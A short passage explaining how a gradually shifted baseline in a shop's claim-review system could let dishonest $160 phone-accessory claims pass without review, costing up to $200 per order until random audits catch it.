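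A manipulated baseline could still do some harm. If enough dishonest claims made $160 look normal for a phone accessory, the next dishonest claim for that amount would go through without review. The shop could lose up to $200 per order this way and would have to rely on random audits to find out.
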